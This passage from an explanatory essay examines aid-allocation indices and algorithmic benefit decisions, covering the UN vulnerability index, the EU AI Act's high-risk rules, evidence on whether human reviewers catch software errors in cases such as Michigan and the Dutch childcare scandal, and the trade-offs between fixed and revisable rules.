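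The tool left out race, but on 20 January 2025 President Trump still revoked the order that had created it, and its website went offline within days. He didn't have to show that the index was wrong, because a president can cancel an earlier president's order. California's reserved share is in a state law, so the legislature would have to vote to remove it.

The government had published the tool's code and data, and a coalition of researchers and non-profit groups called Public Environmental Data Partners soon put a working copy online. It did the same for EJScreen, the Environmental Protection Agency's mapping tool, which went offline that February. Residents can still look up their tract, and states can use the list. Residents can also ask the volunteers to correct errors, but the volunteers don't award grants, and the copy doesn't oblige any federal agency to spend money in the places it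 lists.

### An index with few users

The MVI has kept its official standing, but few organisations use it. The UN General Assembly adopted it in August 2024 and called on the UN system to test it. In the Pact for the Future, a declaration adopted the following month, world leaders asked international financial organisations and development banks to consider it, as appropriate.

Eight months after the MVI's adoption, *Assessment of the UN Development System's consideration of Multidimensional Vulnerability* (Marinescu, 2025), a study for the UN secretariat, found that no UN organisation planned its work around vulnerability as the MVI defines it. Only the World Health Organization had committed to a trial. The others hadn't refused outright, but the index was new, many staff knew little about it, and their governing bodies hadn't told them to use it. More than 70% of the organisations in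 the UN's development group were due to replace their strategic plans in 2025 or 2026, which gave them a good opportunity to include the index.

A deeper reason is that the index measures things that aid agencies can't change. An agency planning a health programme for the next few years takes a country's distance from world markets as given and looks for problems it can reduce. Marinescu replies that knowing the fixed obstacles would help agencies set realistic targets and budget for the extra cost. This is a good argument for using the MVI to decide how much help a country gets. She is less convincing when she suggests updating the index regularly to measure whether programmes work, because the panel deliberately chose inherited conditions and long-term averages that current policy would barely move.

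The MVI also has a second part, a detailed profile of each country that includes weaknesses its government can change. A country that thinks its score misses something can explain its circumstances there. But the explanation doesn't change the score, so a fund that uses only the score in its formula won't take it into account.

Use of the Multidimensional Vulnerability Index (MVI) has grown a little since then through the UN's 2026 pilots, though the Loss and Damage Fund has put off using any index. The UN still uses an older vulnerability index, along with measures of income, health and education, to decide which countries count as least developed. The voluntary clause that made the MVI easier to adopt also lets each of these bodies decline it without giving a reason.

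### What European law requires

Outside emergencies, people who depend on public benefits rarely have another agency to turn to. *Recital 58*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, describes claimants as typically dependent on their benefits and "in a vulnerable position" towards the authorities. The Act therefore classes AI that judges eligibility for benefits as high-risk. Suppliers must manage the systems' risks, check the quality of their data, document how they work, and design them so that people can oversee them. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the law, adds that public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system.

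These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027, because the technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI by then. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time. She objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, whereas a claimant might object that the delay postpones their protection by 16 months.

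Older systems have more time to comply. If a city starts using a benefit-ranking system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, the city and its supplier have until 2 August 2030. This gives them a reason to avoid major improvements to a flawed system, since those would make the duties apply sooner.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* uses examples to show the limits of the high-risk category. A system that ranks applications for income support when money or staff are short is high-risk, because the order affects who gets help and when. A public authority's system would therefore still be high-risk even if it followed AllotNet's rule against automatic rejection. A tool that only summarises medical reports for a caseworker is exempt from the main duties if she reviews the relevant information in the reports herself before deciding, which assumes she has time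 to read them.

The high-risk category covers decisions about natural persons, so a system that scores districts or countries probably falls outside it, however much money depends on the score. A formula that officials wrote entirely by hand may not count as AI. Nowak points out that a charity ranking its own applicants is clearly covered only if it acts for a public authority. European equivalents of Louisiana's grant formula, the MVI and GiveDirectly's programmes could therefore all fall outside the high-risk rules.

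*Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission, also gives a person harmed by a decision the right to ask the authority to explain the AI's role and the decision's main elements. This could help her work out which kind of appeal to make, but it doesn't require anyone to change the result. Although the provision's start date hasn't moved, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so she probably can't rely on it before then.

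AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, notes that this right matters only where data protection law doesn't already provide one. Under that older law, people can already generally demand human review of a fully automated decision that has serious effects, and can contest it. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about credit scores, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the organisation that receives it relies on it heavily. An agency therefore can't avoid the law just by having an official approve whatever the software recommends.

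The Act also sets out who is responsible when a system's purpose changes. Suppose an authority (the "deployer" in the Act) buys a model from a supplier (the "provider") to find poor households, then uses it to pay flood compensation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the law, shows that an unplanned change to the purpose for which the provider assessed a system is a "substantial modification". An authority that makes such a change to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. However, a provider can plan some changes in advance and include them in its original assessment.

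### Whether reviewers catch the errors

These laws all rely on people to correct the software, but the evidence that they do so is mixed. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, online participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend or miss their court date. Those who saw an algorithm's score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and couldn't judge its accuracy or their own. The score also raised their estimates of risk more for Black defendants than for white ones. Green later examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. He also worried that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable.

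Real caseworkers can do better than the participants in Green and Chen's experiment, who had only a short description of each defendant and no experience of the work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline use a risk score to help them decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault once produced wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, though nobody had told them about the fault. Staff could hear what the caller alleged and look up the family's records, so they had evidence besides the score.

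The Dutch tax authority used a model to select childcare benefit claims for checking, and foreign nationality raised a claim's risk score. According to Amnesty International, the officials who checked the claims got no explanation of why the model had selected them. The authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

A reviewer may also know that a result is wrong and have no power to change it. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to decide how many hours of home care disabled people needed. Nurses still visited patients and filled in the questionnaire, but they couldn't change the number of hours. Patients who lost hours sued, and the case revealed a coding error involving cerebral palsy that had affected hundreds of people. The court blocked the system because the state hadn't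 followed the proper procedure for making a new rule.

Michigan's unemployment fraud cases give a rough measure of how much human involvement reduces errors. Between 2013 and 2015, the state used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. When it later reviewed about 22,000 accusations made by the software alone, it found that 93% were wrong. Of about 31,000 cases with some human involvement, 44% were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so human involvement may not explain the whole difference, and a 44% error rate is still disastrous for the people accused.

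Reviewers who see only appeals miss the mistakes that nobody appeals. Suppose a system rejects 10,000 families, 2,000 of them wrongly, and 200 of those 2,000 appeal. If reviewers correct 80% of these decisions, they help 160 families and leave 1,840 wrongly without aid. A reviewer who also checked 500 randomly chosen rejections would find about 100 mistakes, enough to show that the problem is in the system rather than in a few individual cases.

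### Fixed rules and revisable ones

The main benefit of a fixed rule is that people can plan around it. Suppose the district of Upland needs five years of funding to build and staff a hospital, and the government revises its index every year. If each revision has a one-in-five chance of dropping Upland, the district has a 41% chance of keeping its funding through all four revisions.

Fixed rules also give lobbyists fewer opportunities. A change in the weights that moves $3 million to Coast is worth $30 to each of its 100,000 people and costs the 600,000 people elsewhere $5 each. Coast's residents therefore have more reason to attend a hearing on the weights, and annual revisions give them one every year.

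But a fixed rule goes out of date. Malawi's drought insurance failed because farmers had switched to a different type of maize and the model still assumed the old one. A rule that stays the same long enough also becomes easy to exploit, as happened in Colombia once officials had learned the poverty formula. And if the original weights favour people who had influence when the government set the weights, keeping the rule unchanged protects their advantage.

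The choice can differ for each part of the system. An agency should correct factual errors at any time, because corrections apply the rule without changing it. It can reconsider weights and indicators on a published schedule, perhaps every four or five years, and apply the new version only to new grants. A legislature should set the fund's purpose and its absolute limits, such as a reserved share, because it has to vote in public to change them. OEHHA's process came close to this for data, but nothing limits how often an agency can answer "not feasible". The schedule should therefore also require the agency to decide each rule appeal and give its reasons.

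Retraining an AI system can change the allocation rule without anyone deciding to change it. If a fund retrains its ranking model on new data each month, the model's implicit weights shift, and a family that qualified in March may fail in April with identical answers. The fund should treat retraining as a revision of the rule. It can keep the old version running, score the same applicants with both versions, and publish which groups gain and lose before it switches.

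If a fault can't wait for the scheduled review, an official should be able to suspend the system quickly but not rewrite it. For the next few months at most, payments would follow a simple fallback that the legislature had approved beforehand, such as equal amounts to everyone already on the list. Writing an expiry date into the main rule would be risky, because opponents of the fund could then end it by blocking the renewal. A compulsory review is safer if the old rule stays in force until there is agreement on a new one.
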